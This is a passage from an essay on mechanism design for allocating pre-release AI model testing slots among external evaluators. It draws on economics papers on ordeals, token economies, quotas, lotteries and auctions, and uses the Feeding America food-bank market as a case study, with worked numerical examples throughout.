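### Waiting and shallower access

A developer could also make evaluators wait. Tokarski classes queues, like fees and forms, as "tolls", because queueing takes up time without changing the access evaluators eventually receive. He uses "damages" for reductions in the value of the slot itself, such as delayed access or a shorter or shallower slot.

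Suppose testing the model after its release is worth 2 to every evaluator, and the developer wants to reserve pre-release slots for evaluators who value them at more than 5. It could require work that reduces a slot's net value by 3. An evaluator who values a slot at 5 would then be left with 2 and be indifferent, while one who values it at 10 would keep 7. Or the developer could delay access until a slot was worth only 40% as much. The first evaluator would again be left with 2, but the second would keep only 4, so delay does the most harm to the evaluators the developer is trying to reach.

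Tokarski proves that when only one kind of good is scarce and everyone values the alternative equally, a rule that uses only tolls can replace any rule that uses damages without making any applicant worse off. Damages can help when two kinds of good are scarce and people who value one highly also tend to value the other highly. But delaying pre-release access has another drawback, which the model leaves out. An evaluator may find a danger only after the launch, too late to change the release decision.

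### Giving up ordinary access

A developer can ask evaluators to give up something else it provides, rather than to complete a task. *Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money* (Cavallo, 2014) studies one scarce good and a plentiful one that everyone values equally. The scarce good could be a pre-release slot, and the plentiful one a package of credits for the developer's public models. Each applicant can use only one of the two.

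Suppose the credits are worth 1 to everyone, and the slot is worth 10 to K, 2 to L, 1.5 to M and 1.2 to N. Under one of Cavallo's rules, the highest bidder gives up its credits for a chance of the slot equal to one divided by the second-highest bid. K gets a 1/2 chance, worth 5. If L outbid K, L's chance would be only 1/10, worth 0.2, so L would rather keep its credits. The expected total value to the four evaluators is 8, compared with about 6.7 if the developer gave the slot to one evaluator at random and credits to the rest.

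The rule's weakness is that it leaves the slot empty half the time. When values are closer together, this loses more value than the better choice of evaluator adds. In Cavallo's example, with values of 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, the rule yields 4.1 and a random draw yields 4.6. He proves that if values are independent draws from a distribution with a rising hazard rate, no strategyproof rule that uses only these two goods can beat the random draw on average.

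This changes if the credits that evaluators give up are not wasted. A developer may not count them as a loss, because it can sell the computing capacity to customers. Cavallo's rule for this case divides the slot into enough lottery tickets that each requires giving up less than a full package of credits. Suppose ten evaluators value the slot at between 1 and 4, with every value equally likely. The four highest bidders each get a 25% chance of the slot and give up their credits with an average probability of about 66%. The winner's expected value is 3.32, or 89% of the highest value among the ten, compared with 67% for a random draw. As the number of applicants grows, the rule approaches perfect efficiency.

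Credits work poorly for this purpose, though, because evaluators can also buy them. A rich evaluator that loses its package can buy the same access, so it has in effect paid money for its lottery ticket. A good that the developer does not sell, such as early access to a less important model, would avoid this problem if evaluators valued it about equally.

### Giving up testing days

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, apply a similar idea to divisible resources, such as testing days. Their partial allocation mechanism works out a fair split, then withholds more of an applicant's share the more that applicant's presence reduces the others' benefit.

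The two-applicant version comes from Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel's *Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money*. Suppose a developer has ten days of biology testing and ten days of hacking tests. Applicant K values the ten biology days together at 0.8 and the ten hacking days together at 0.2, while applicant L values them at 0.2 and 0.8.

1. The developer finds the split that maximises the product of the two evaluators' reported values. Here K gets all the biology days and L all the hacking days, so each has a value of 0.8.
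2. Each evaluator keeps a fraction of its share equal to the other's value. Each therefore keeps 80%, or eight days, and four days go unused.

K ends up with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Suppose it instead exaggerated its interest in hacking and reported values of 0.4 for biology and 0.6 for hacking. The first step would give it all the biology days and a sixth of the hacking days, worth 0.83. But L's value would fall to 0.67, so K would keep only two thirds of its share, worth 0.56.

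K does best by telling the truth because its final value is its own value multiplied by L's, and the first step maximises that product when K is truthful. With more applicants, the fraction that K keeps is the product of the others' values in the fair split, divided by what that product would have been if K had not applied.

The partial allocation mechanism gives every applicant at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the value it would get under the fair split. No strategyproof rule can guarantee more than (*n* + 1)/(2*n*), which is 55% for ten applicants. The mechanism's worst case is when everyone wants the same days. With ten such evaluators, each gets only 39% of a tenth of the days, and the developer wastes the other 61% needlessly, since an equal split would also have been strategyproof. For two applicants, Cole and colleagues solve this by computing both the partial allocation and an equal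 split, then choosing the one with the higher total value. This combined rule is still strategyproof and always achieves at least two thirds of the best total.

The two-applicant rule assumes that 80% of the days are worth 80% as much as all of them. That may be roughly true of computing time, but an evaluator that needs a week to set up its tests gets nothing from five days. The mechanism is therefore better for dividing computing budgets or hours of staff support than short access windows.

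### Whether rich evaluators still have an advantage

Hartline and Roughgarden assume that the developer knows how costly a task is to each applicant. In practice, this cost varies among applicants. Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour (2024) show in *Comparison of Screening Devices* that an ordeal then selects people by the value of the good to them divided by their cost of completing the task. Suppose a slot is worth $100,000 to a university group and $40,000 to a large firm. A security certificate costs the university $120,000 because it has to hire consultants, but costs the firm only $20,000 because it already has a compliance team. The firm applies and the university doesn't, so this ordeal is not wealth-blind.

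Among individuals, waiting can favour poorer people. The model in *Equitable screening* (2024) assumes that payments are a greater burden for poorer people and waiting is a greater burden for richer people, and it cites supporting evidence from a benefit programme. But an organisation can pay someone else to wait or fill in forms, so for organisations these tasks are closer to a price. In *Equity-efficiency trade-off in quasi-linear environments*, Dworczak (2023) studies how to divide a fixed sum of money. He finds that requiring an ordeal is better than making equal payments if the people who find the task easiest need money, on average, more than twice as much as everyone else does. The evaluators that find certification easiest probably have the most money.

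An ordeal that selects the right people can still be a bad choice. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a government can give one dollar each to two thirds of a population split equally among poor, middle-income and rich people. It values a dollar at 3 for the poor, 1 for the middle group and 0 for the rich. One task costs the three groups $0.98, $0.99 and $1, so it excludes only the rich, but it uses up nearly all of the benefit and yields a net value of 0.02 per person. A lottery yields 0.89. A second task wrongly excludes the middle group instead of the rich, yet it yields 0.995 because it costs the poor only half a cent. An ordeal works well only if it is far easier for the intended recipients than for the people it excludes.

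A developer could choose tasks that depend on skill more than money, such as finding a planted flaw in a public model. It could also keep the task modest and draw lots among those who complete it, an approach that *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents* (2023) supports. Suppose a slot is worth $100,000 to each of two evaluators. The task costs a skilled group $20,000, which is all it has, and a less skilled but richer group $60,000. If everyone who completes the task gets a slot, both groups apply. Raising both costs by two thirds would deter the richer group, but the skilled group could no longer afford the task. If the developer instead keeps the original task and gives those who complete it a 50% chance of a slot, the expected prize falls to $50,000, so the richer group drops out and the skilled group still applies.

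## The case for tokens and turns over many releases

When evaluators compete through wasted effort, nobody receives what they give up. An evaluator could instead get a slot by giving up a later one, which would go to another evaluator. The earlier proof that free reports cannot separate high values from low ones assumed there would be no later slots. If there are, claiming a high value can mean giving one up, which wastes no money or time.

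Suppose a developer offers one slot at each of two releases. Evaluators K and L each value a slot at either 10 or 2, with equal probability, and learn its value only when the release arrives. Each has one priority claim to use across the two releases. A claim beats no claim, and a coin toss settles ties. If K uses its claim at the first release, its chance of getting the first slot rises by 50 percentage points and its chance of getting the second falls by the same amount, whatever L does. The second slot is worth 6 on average, so K uses its claim at the first release if that slot is worth 10 and waits if it is worth 2.

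The first slot therefore goes to whichever evaluator values it more, for an average value of 8. The second averages only 6, because the evaluator who still has a claim will use it even if the slot is worth only 2 to them. The average total is 14, compared with 12 from two lotteries and 16 under the first-best assignment.

### Tokens in a single round

Tokens, which can only buy slots, are useful even for a single release. In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a pseudomarket in which everyone gets the same budget to buy chances of getting different goods. An organiser sets the prices so that demand matches supply.

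Token prices can produce the arrangement that rankings did not in the earlier example, where K valued three slots at 10, 9 and 0, and L and M each valued them at 10, 1 and 0. If each evaluator has one token and the slots cost 2, 1 and 0 tokens, K buys the middle slot outright. L and M each buy a half chance of the best slot, and the one who loses takes the free slot. All three do better than they would with equal chances of every slot.

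Zhou's theorem implies that this pseudomarket is not strategyproof. With only three evaluators, each can move the prices by misstating what it wants. Like other one-round rules without payments, it also reveals only relative values. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) defines a version in which buyers receive credits before they learn what they want, spread them over the items and cannot save them. A buyer who values every item more therefore has no more credits to spend.

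In 2011, Eric Budish extended pseudomarkets to bundles of indivisible goods, such as a student's timetable. Suppose two evaluators with equal budgets want the same pair of slots, one on an early checkpoint and one on the launch candidate. At any price, either both can afford the pair or neither can. Budish's solution is to make the budgets slightly unequal, so that at some price only one evaluator can afford the pair. According to *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023), organisations have used pseudomarkets to allocate university courses, donated food and cloud computing.

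### Rationing priority claims

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows how repetition can limit exaggerated claims without any currency. If an allocator faces many similar decisions and knows how often each participant's value is high, it can require reports to match that frequency. For example, a participant whose value is high 30% of the time must report a high value in 30% of the decisions.

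Suppose K and L compete for one slot at each of ten releases. A slot is worth 10 to an evaluator if the new model suits its tests, which happens with probability 0.3, and 2 otherwise. Each evaluator may claim high priority three times. As before, a claim always adds 50 percentage points to K's chance of getting the slot, so it adds 5 to K's expected value if the slot is worth 10 and 1 if it is worth 2. K's best strategy is to claim whenever a slot is worth 10, until its claims run out, and to use any that remain on the final releases.

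The quota sometimes forces K to mislabel a release. K will have exactly three high-value releases in ten only 27% of the time. If it has five, it must report two of them as ordinary. On average, K must mislabel 1.1 releases out of ten, but only 3.6 out of a hundred, because the share of high-value releases varies less over a longer run.

| Releases | Claims each | Average value per release | Share of the possible gain over a lottery |
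|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.40 | 0% |
| 10 | 3 | 5.63 | 73% |
| 40 | 12 | 5.85 | 86% |
| 100 | 30 | 5.93 | 91% |
| First-best | – | 6.08 | 100% |

If slots can take many values, K also has to judge when to wait. Suppose each slot is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and K has one claim left. With nine more releases to come, K should claim the current slot only if it is worth more than 8.5, but that threshold falls to 5 when only one more release is to come.

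Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a much more general result. As the number of linked decisions grows, participants can get close to what they would receive if the allocator knew all the values, whatever the others do, by being as honest as their quotas allow. The most any member of a colluding group can gain also shrinks towards zero. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one of the definitions, but the theorem still holds.

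The theorem assumes that values are independent across decisions and participants, and that the allocator knows how often each value occurs. Quotas therefore show *when* an evaluator most wants a slot, but not whether it generally wants slots more than others do. If A valued every slot at 10 and J valued every slot at 1, equal quotas would give them equal access.

### Future access as a price

A quota is coarse because every claim uses up the same amount of it. *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* (Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, 2019) describes a rule that instead adjusts each participant's future prospects according to the values reported. The allocator tracks the future value it has promised each participant. Reporting a higher value raises a participant's chance of getting the good now but lowers its promise. When a rival reports a higher value, the participant's promise rises in compensation.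 The good goes to the participant with the highest weighted report, and a participant with a small promise gets a small weight.

Let β, between 0 and 1, be the weight that an evaluator gives to the next release relative to this one. Let *x*(*v*) be its average chance of a slot now if it reports *v*, and *W*(*v*) the average value per release it is promised from then on. Honesty is best if

*W*(0) − *W*(*v*) = ((1 − β)/β) × (*v* · *x*(*v*) − the area under *x* between 0 and *v*).

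The second bracket equals the payment in Myerson's auction formula. In the earlier example, an evaluator with a value above 5 paid 2 to raise its chance of access from 20% to 60%. If β is 0.9, the developer could instead lower the average value it promises the evaluator per later release by 0.22. The evaluator would lose the equivalent of 2 today, and the developer could offer that future access to others.

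This comes closer to the first-best when participants are more patient. Balseiro and colleagues assume that the process never ends, that everyone knows how values are distributed, and that each participant's values are independent over time. For two participants, the shortfall is proportional to 1 − β, where β is the discount factor, and no rule can make it shrink faster as β approaches 1. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) extends the result to any number of participants.

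| Rule | Participants | Shortfall from first-best, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas that restart after a set number of rounds | Two | √(1 − β) at best |
| Balseiro and colleagues | Two | 1 − β |
| Balseiro and colleagues | *n* | (1 − β)^(1/(*n* + 4)) at most |
| Blanchard and Jaillet, any distribution of values | Any number | √(1 − β) at most |
| Blanchard and Jaillet, smoothly spread values | Any number | 1 − β |

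With ten participants and a β of 0.99, the last three expressions equal about 0.72, 0.1 and 0.01. The constants matter too, so these figures show only how much the later work improved the guarantee.

Blanchard and Jaillet also cover a fixed number of rounds, *T*. The average shortfall per round is at most of order 1/√*T*, so quadrupling the number of releases halves the bound. The shortfall generally can't shrink faster than 1/*T*, because in the last round the allocator has nothing left to promise or withhold, as in the two-release example.

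If K and L both value a slot at about 10, the developer can give it to whichever one it owes and lose almost no value. When values are rarely close, the developer has to settle what it owes by giving a slot to an evaluator that wants it much less. The method therefore works best when evaluators often value slots about equally, although a simple lottery also loses little when their values are always close.

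### How participants get shut out

Under Balseiro and colleagues' rule, an evaluator can lose almost all its future access by reporting honestly. If several releases in a row suit it, it reports high values, and each high report lowers the future access it is promised. That promise can't fall below zero, so when it gets close the developer has no penalty left to impose. The rule then stops using that evaluator's reports and gives it the same small chance at every later release.

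In simulations with two participants, this happened after an average of 409 rounds at one level of patience and 1,396 at a higher one, so greater patience delays the problem but does not prevent it. Allocation was nearly efficient before this happened and much worse afterwards.

Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, find something similar with one participant and a good that is costly to provide. The value the participant places on the good switches between two levels, and the current level helps predict the next. Under the best rule, efficiency falls over time. The participant can end up never receiving the good again, which economists call immiseration, or always receiving it.

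Permanently excluding an evaluator would be hard to defend, since the public would lose a good tester only because it had been useful several times in a row. A developer could avoid this by resetting the accounts every ten releases or so. Balseiro and colleagues' analysis of restarting quotas suggests that this has a drawback, because the shortfall under such quotas shrinks more slowly as participants become more patient. But no evaluator would be shut out for longer than one cycle.

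### Running an auction in tokens

A token auction is easier to understand than an account of promised values, which few evaluators would want to follow. Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer showed how to build a token auction from almost any auction for money. According to *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025), their method can imitate any monetary mechanism, with an efficiency loss that approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

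The allocator first estimates how much each participant would spend if the auctions used money, then gives it about that many tokens, as *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains. In the earlier auction with ten evaluators, three slots and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winners paid a total of 1.91, so each evaluator would spend an average of 0.19 per release, or 7.6 over forty releases. The developer would give each evaluator 7.6 tokens and run the usual auction at every release. In a related template in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025), a participant has to sit out once its balance no longer covers the highest price it might face.

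An evaluator bids less for a slot it barely wants because it may need the tokens later. But unspent tokens are worthless at the end, and an unlucky evaluator may run out early, so honest bidding is only approximately optimal. Blanchard and Jaillet report that the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log *T*/*T*), where *T* is the number of rounds, which is slow for a process with ten or twenty rounds.

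*To Spend or to Gain* (2024) criticises the method because the allocator must know exactly how every user's values are distributed. A developer doesn't know this about evaluators. *Robust Equilibria* raises the deeper objection that, without money, one participant's value can't be meaningfully compared with another's. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to maximise total value and instead ask what each participant can secure for itself.

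The simplest rule resembles taking turns. At each release, evaluators say only whether they want the slot, and it goes to the one among those who want it that has won least so far relative to its fair share. According to *Robust Equilibria*, an evaluator can secure at least half of what it would get by picking its fair share of the releases with no rivals, however the others behave. The developer doesn't need to know how much any evaluator values a slot.

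*Online Resource Sharing* (2025) studies a repeated auction in which participants start with tokens in proportion to their fair shares and the winner gives up the tokens it bid. It shows that participants can guarantee themselves more by randomising their bids. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) proves a limit on how much strategic bidding can worsen the outcome of a repeated auction of this kind. A bound of 1.283 means even the worst equilibrium achieves at least 78% of the best possible outcome.

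### The food-bank market

The best evidence that tokens work in practice comes from Feeding America, a US charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it used a queue. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload (Prendergast, 2017, *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*). A refusal counted against it as much as an acceptance. Feeding America didn't know what each food bank already had, and once offered potatoes to an Idaho food bank with a warehouse full of them.

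Prendergast, an economist, helped to design the replacement, known as the Choice System. Food banks bid for truckloads in an artificial currency called shares:

- A food bank's budget depends on the number of poor people in its area. It cannot buy shares with money.
- Sealed-bid auctions take place twice a day, and the winner pays its bid. About 50 truckloads were on offer each day in the period Prendergast studied.
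- Every night, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, using the same measure of need.
- Food banks can save shares, and the smaller ones can borrow them without interest. Several can also bid together for one load.
- For unwanted loads, bids can go down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank earns shares by taking them.

The prices showed differences that the queue had hidden. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with plenty of local donations saved their shares for scarce goods, while poorer ones bought large amounts of cheap food. Between 2005 and 2011, the food banks that mostly bought cheap food got 66% more of it than under the old system, and 10% more of the expensive kind.

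*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. *Choice by Design* (Altmann) simulates both systems using bids from 2014 to 2017 and finds a gain equivalent to 32.7% more food, with 87.9% of food banks better off on average. Neither estimate comes from an experiment, but they rely on different methods and both are large.

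Altmann also attributes 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and another 48% to offering many loads at once so that bidders can compare them. An AI developer could copy the second feature without tokens by announcing several months of slots together instead of approaching evaluators one release at a time.

The designers expected a pound of food to sell for about one share, but an early draft, Prendergast (2015), *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, puts the average at 0.17. Prices then fell to 0.07 in 2013 and 0.06 in 2014, probably because the mix of food had changed. The food banks adjusted quickly, which is easier with daily auctions than with a few a year.

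Tokens also can't increase the supply of a scarce good. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank that tried to buy baby formula during a government shutdown. A New York food bank bought the load for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account.

### Few releases and lasting preferences

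Prendergast gives two main reasons the system works. Food arrives constantly, so a bidder that finds nothing it wants today won't wait long. And food banks last for decades, so they can save for later.

Prendergast's data cover 64,570 auctions in six and a half years, but developers release frontier models much less often. If a developer released eight models a year, forty releases would take five years, and by then some evaluators would have closed and others would have changed what they test. In the example with quotas, ten releases were enough to capture 73% of the possible gain, but that example had only two evaluators, two possible values and known probabilities.

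A developer could create more rounds by dividing each release into slots for different risks, or by offering access at fixed dates between launches, as with METR's periodic risk reports. But slots on the same model are not independent draws. If a model is unusually good at biology, every biosecurity group will want it, and the developer will learn little more from several slots on that model than from one.

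Most of the theory also assumes that an evaluator's value for access to one release is independent of its value for access to the next. An evaluator's expertise changes slowly, so a group that is keen on one model is likely to be keen on the next. Suppose a slot is always worth 10 to K and 1 to L. If each could give up the next slot to get this one, K would gain 10 and lose 10, while L would gain 1 and lose 1. The trade is equally attractive to both, so their choices don't reveal who values the slot more. Guo and Hörner likewise find that persistent values make the problem harder.

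Tokens are more useful when evaluators' preferences vary from one release to the next. An evaluator may have a new test ready in March and nothing new in June, or its best researcher may be on leave. A hacking specialist may care much more about a coding agent than about a small update to a chatbot. Usually only the evaluator knows these things.

Evaluators will give up access now in exchange for access later only if they believe they will get it. The theoretical models assume that the allocator can bind itself for years, but a developer can change its mind or suspend access, as Anthropic did with outside hacking tests in 2026. An evaluator that had saved tokens for such a test would have had to wait, and if this happened a few times, evaluators would use their tokens as soon as they got them.

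### Budgets, newcomers and collusion

Feeding America could base its budgets on poverty, which official statistics measure, but there is no comparable figure for the public value of an evaluator's work. Equal budgets would treat A and J alike, and unequal budgets would require something like the merit scores discussed earlier. Tokens therefore still require reviewers, but the reviewers can judge each evaluator once every year or two and let the evaluators decide when to spend their tokens.

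Newcomers also need a budget. If the developer hands out all the tokens at the start, a group founded two years later has none. If every new organisation gets a full budget, an existing one can set up affiliates to collect more. Redistributing spent tokens after each release, much as Feeding America redistributes spent shares every night, gives newcomers a steady income instead of a large sum on arrival. A limit on savings would stop older groups from outbidding newcomers with hoarded tokens. Feeding America stops giving shares to any food bank that has saved 200,000.

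Collusion is a bigger danger with few bidders than among 200 food banks. If A and B are the only two groups that test for biological risks, they could agree never to bid against each other, win biology slots with almost no tokens, and use the tokens they save to outbid C for other slots. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result that such gains disappear applies to a large number of decisions, not to ten. A quota of claims would limit the damage, because A and B couldn't save tokens by bidding low.

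Some cooperation would help, however. Two small groups that each have half of what a thorough test needs could bid jointly and share the slot. In the food-bank market, joint bids made up between 1.2% and 2% of winning bids from 2005 to 2011, but a few small food banks relied on them heavily.

Evaluators could also secretly sell tokens to each other. Allocation would then depend partly on wealth, since a rich firm could buy a small non-profit's access. The developer can refuse to transfer tokens between accounts, but it can't easily stop one evaluator from paying another not to bid.

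### One currency for several developers

If several developers accepted the same tokens, evaluators would wait less between opportunities. Three developers with eight releases a year each would together reach forty releases in 20 months, while one alone would take five years. An evaluator could also skip a model that didn't suit it without guessing when the same developer would release another.

Developers could also learn from the prices how much evaluators value deeper access. A three-day black-box slot, for example, would sell for fewer tokens than four weeks with a model's chain of thought. Slots that nobody wanted, such as those for a minor update, could have a negative price, so a group that tested the update would earn tokens towards a place on the next major model.

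But developers would have to agree on who gets tokens and how many. If each developer could issue its own, it could give large budgets to evaluators it liked, who would spend them on its competitors' slots. The number of tokens would also have to grow with the number of slots, or slots would go for fewer tokens and past winning bids would become a poor guide to how much to bid. A developer whose slots went for few tokens might leave the system rather than let everyone see how little evaluators thought of its terms.

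A shared system could start with slots that evaluators already hold. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) studies air-traffic slots, which holders can exchange for credits to use later. Similarly, an evaluator whose tests weren't ready could release its slot to another approved group and spend the credits on access to a different developer's model.

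## Whether willingness to pay tracks the public value of an evaluation

Auctions, ordeals and tokens all favour evaluators that badly want a slot, but those evaluators may do little of public use with it. In the example with ten evaluators, selling the three slots produces a public value of 27 if the evaluators that would pay most also do the best work, and 6 if they do the worst. A lottery averages 16.5 in both cases. A free lottery is therefore less efficient than selling the slots when evaluators that do more valuable work would pay more, and more efficient when they would pay less. If willingness to pay and public value are unrelated, the two methods do equally well on average, and the lottery is simpler to run.

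### What a price can sort

In the 2013 paper on market and non-market mechanisms, Condorelli works out the best rule for an allocator whose aim may be unrelated to revenue or the recipients' benefit. The allocator has a few identical goods and wants to give them to applicants with certain traits, some of which it cannot observe. It can observe other characteristics and can use payments to learn how much each applicant would pay.

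A developer that charges for access can learn only how much each evaluator would pay for it. Suppose a small group with excellent tests and a firm with poor ones would each pay up to $50,000 for a slot. They will respond in the same way to any offer that combines a chance of a slot with a payment, so the developer can't use such offers to tell them apart. Unless it can already see the difference, it can't be sure of reaching the first-best allocation, in which slots go to the evaluators whose work has the most public value.

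Payments also sort applicants in only one direction. Let *x*(*w*) be the chance of a slot for an evaluator that would pay up to *w*, and *p*(*w*) its expected payment. Honesty requires

*w* · *x*(*w*) − *p*(*w*) ≥ *w* · *x*(*w*′) − *p*(*w*′),

and the same with *w* and *w*′ swapped. Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves

(*w* − *w*′) × (*x*(*w*) − *x*(*w*′)) ≥ 0.

An evaluator willing to pay more must have at least as good a chance of getting access as one willing to pay less. If the evaluators willing to pay least did the best work, the developer would want to favour low bids, but then everyone would bid low, so the best it could do would be to ignore the bids.

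The right rule therefore depends on how average public value changes as willingness to pay rises. For applicants who look alike to the developer, Condorelli's results are:

| Average public value, as willingness to pay rises | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Auction |
| Falls throughout | Free lottery |
| Falls, then rises | Auction with a minimum bid, then a free lottery for any slots left |
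| Rises, then falls | Auction with a maximum bid, and a lottery if too many applicants bid the maximum |

The last row could well describe evaluators. Suppose a third of applicants would pay almost nothing and produce an average public value of 3, because they have no tests ready. Another third would pay a moderate amount and produce 8, and the final third would pay a great deal, mainly for publicity, and produce 5. An auction without a cap on bids picks from the final third first. With a cap that makes the second and third groups tie, a random draw between them yields an average of 6.5.

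When applicants visibly differ, the developer should also take those differences into account. If bids are uninformative, the best rule without payments ranks applicants by expected public value, which amounts to choosing on merit. If bids are informative, the best auction favours applicants that look stronger, so a group with a good record could beat a slightly higher bid from an unknown group. Condorelli also describes a mixed rule that gives the good free to every member of one group and sells the remaining units to a second group.

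Opponents of prices can't reject an auction merely because its purpose is public safety rather than profit, since the highest bidders may still be the evaluators that would do the most for safety. Condorelli treats whether to use an auction as an empirical question about how the traits that matter relate to willingness to pay.

### A formula for comparing rules

A simple formula shows how much that relationship matters. It is an illustration based on standard statistics, not a published finding about evaluators. Suppose public value has mean μ and standard deviation σ across applicants, and the developer ranks them by an index, which could be a bid or a merit score. Let *z* be an applicant's index, measured in standard deviations from the average, and ρ the correlation between the index and public value. If the two are jointly normal, then

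public value = μ + ρσ*z* + an error unrelated to *z*.

The developer picks the *k* applicants out of *n* with the highest *z*. The error averages zero among them, so the expected public value per slot is

μ + ρσ · *m*(*n*, *k*),

where *m*(*n*, *k*) is the average of the *k* highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten draws, the top three average 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66, so *m*(10, 3) is about 1.07. A lottery is an index with a ρ of zero.

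Setting μ at 5.5 and σ at 3, close to the values in the example with ten evaluators, gives these results for three slots:

| Correlation of the index with public value | Average per slot | Total |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| 0 (lottery) | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 19.4 |
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 22.3 |
| 1 (values known) | 8.7 | 26.1 |

The gain over a lottery is proportional to ρ, so even a poor index is worth using if it takes little effort to produce. More competition increases both the gain from a good index and the loss from a perverse one. With twenty applicants for three slots, *m* rises to 1.47, and both grow by more than a third.

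A merit score takes reviewers' time, while a bid is nearly free to collect. If reviewing all ten applications uses up *C* units of value, a price beats a merit score when

ρ(price) > ρ(merit) − *C* / (*k*σ*m*).

With the numbers above, a review that uses up 1 unit is worthwhile only if its correlation is about 0.10 higher than that of the alternative, whether a price or a lottery. Disagreement among reviewers limits how high a review's correlation can be. If half of the variation in one reviewer's scores is personal opinion, as Cortes and Lawrence estimated for a machine learning conference, the correlation between those scores and quality cannot exceed about 0.71.

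A developer could also combine bids with merit scores. If merit scores have a correlation of 0.5 with public value, bids have a correlation of 0.3 with it, and scores and bids are uncorrelated with each other, the best weighted average has a correlation of 0.58. But if bids are high only because well-known groups raise more money, and reviewers already take reputation into account, the bids add no information about public value.

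The rule a developer uses to allocate access can also affect how many slots are worth opening. Holzer and McConnell (2016), in *A Model of Access in the Absence of Markets*, imagine a public facility that costs $7 to provide and has room for two of three users, who value it at $2, $4 and $6. The facility yields $10 if the two users who value it most get in, $8 on average if access is random, and $6 if the two who value it least always arrive first, so it is worth providing in the first two cases but not the third.

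### A poor non-profit and a rich vendor

Suppose a non-profit and a commercial vendor apply for one slot. The non-profit's evaluation would be worth 10 units to the public and the vendor's 4. The non-profit values the slot at $200,000 but can raise only $30,000. The vendor values it at $80,000 and can pay that much.

In a second-price auction, the vendor wins and pays $30,000, and its evaluation has a public value of 4. A lottery yields an average public value of 7. A reviewer who identifies the better evaluator 80% of the time yields an average of 8.8, which beats the lottery as long as the review uses up less than 1.8 of that value.

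The auction fails here only because of the non-profit's budget, since the non-profit has the higher private value. A grant of $100,000 would raise its willingness to pay to $130,000, and it would win. But it would then pay the developer $80,000, mostly from the grant, so a charity's money would go to an AI company.

Now suppose the vendor values the slot at $250,000 because its salespeople can mention it to clients. The grant no longer helps, and neither would an unlimited budget for the non-profit, because the vendor values the slot more.

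A 2009 working paper by Condorelli covers the first version of this problem, in which applicants differ in both how much they value a good and how hard it is for them to part with money. Free allocation may be best if the applicants who value the good most also find money hardest to spare. In the 2013 paper's numerical example, the average value is about 3.1 among applicants with the lowest willingness to pay and 2 among those with the highest, so a lottery is best.

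### Budget limits without resale

Tight budgets alone do not make a lottery better than a price. In *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, Che, Gale and Kim (2013) compare three ways to allocate a good among a large population in which some people can't afford to pay what it is worth to them: selling it at the market price, selling it by lottery at a lower price with resale allowed, and running the same lottery with resale banned. They assume that wealth is unrelated to value, and they aim to maximise the value that recipients themselves place on the good.

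Suppose values and budgets are both evenly spread between 0 and 1, the lottery is free, and there are slots for 30% of applicants. The paper's formulas then give:

| Rule | Average private value per slot |
|---|---|
| First-best | 0.85 |
| Free lottery with resale | 0.76 |
| Sale at the market price | 0.73 |
| Free lottery without resale | 0.50 |

The market price of about 0.45 excludes poor applicants with high values and everyone with a value below 0.45, while a free lottery admits applicants from both groups. If winners may resell, the lottery does better than the market, because winners with low values sell to applicants who can pay and poor winners with high values keep their slots.

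An evaluator can't resell a slot, because the developer gives access to a particular organisation after checking its security. The lottery does better than the market only when resale is possible, and without resale the market does better. In this example, willingness to pay has a correlation of 0.61 with private value, even though half of the applicants can't afford to pay as much as a slot is worth to them. A lottery without resale can do better than a price only if the evaluators that the price excludes tend to do better work than those it admits.

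Allowing resale would be a poor remedy. It attracts applicants who want only to sell. Che and colleagues note that the US government received nearly 400,000 applications when it gave out mobile phone licences by lottery. In their model, the best possible rule approaches an ordinary market as the number of such speculators grows. Resale would also defeat the purpose of a lottery in the cases where Condorelli recommends one, since slots would go to whoever would pay most. Even if resale were banned, a rich firm could get some of the benefit of buying a slot by funding the winner or hiring its staff.

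Che and colleagues also find paid rules that do better than a single market price, and some of these work without resale. Suppose a large field divides equally into four types, rich or poor, with a private value of 10 or 4. The poor can spend at most 2, and there are slots for 30% of applicants. At the market price of 4, a sixth of the slots go to evaluators that value them at only 4. The developer could instead offer three options:

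- a certain slot for 8.4,
- a 20% chance of a slot, at a price of 2 for those who win, or
- a payment of 0.4 for staying out.

Evaluators that value a slot highly buy one outright if they are rich and take the 20% chance of one if they are poor. Those that value it less gain at least as much from the cash offered for staying out as from that chance, so they can take the cash, and every slot goes to an evaluator that values it at 10. No evaluator spends more than it has, and the developer still makes money. However, the rule depends on payments, and an offer to pay evaluators for staying out would attract organisations that never meant to test anything.

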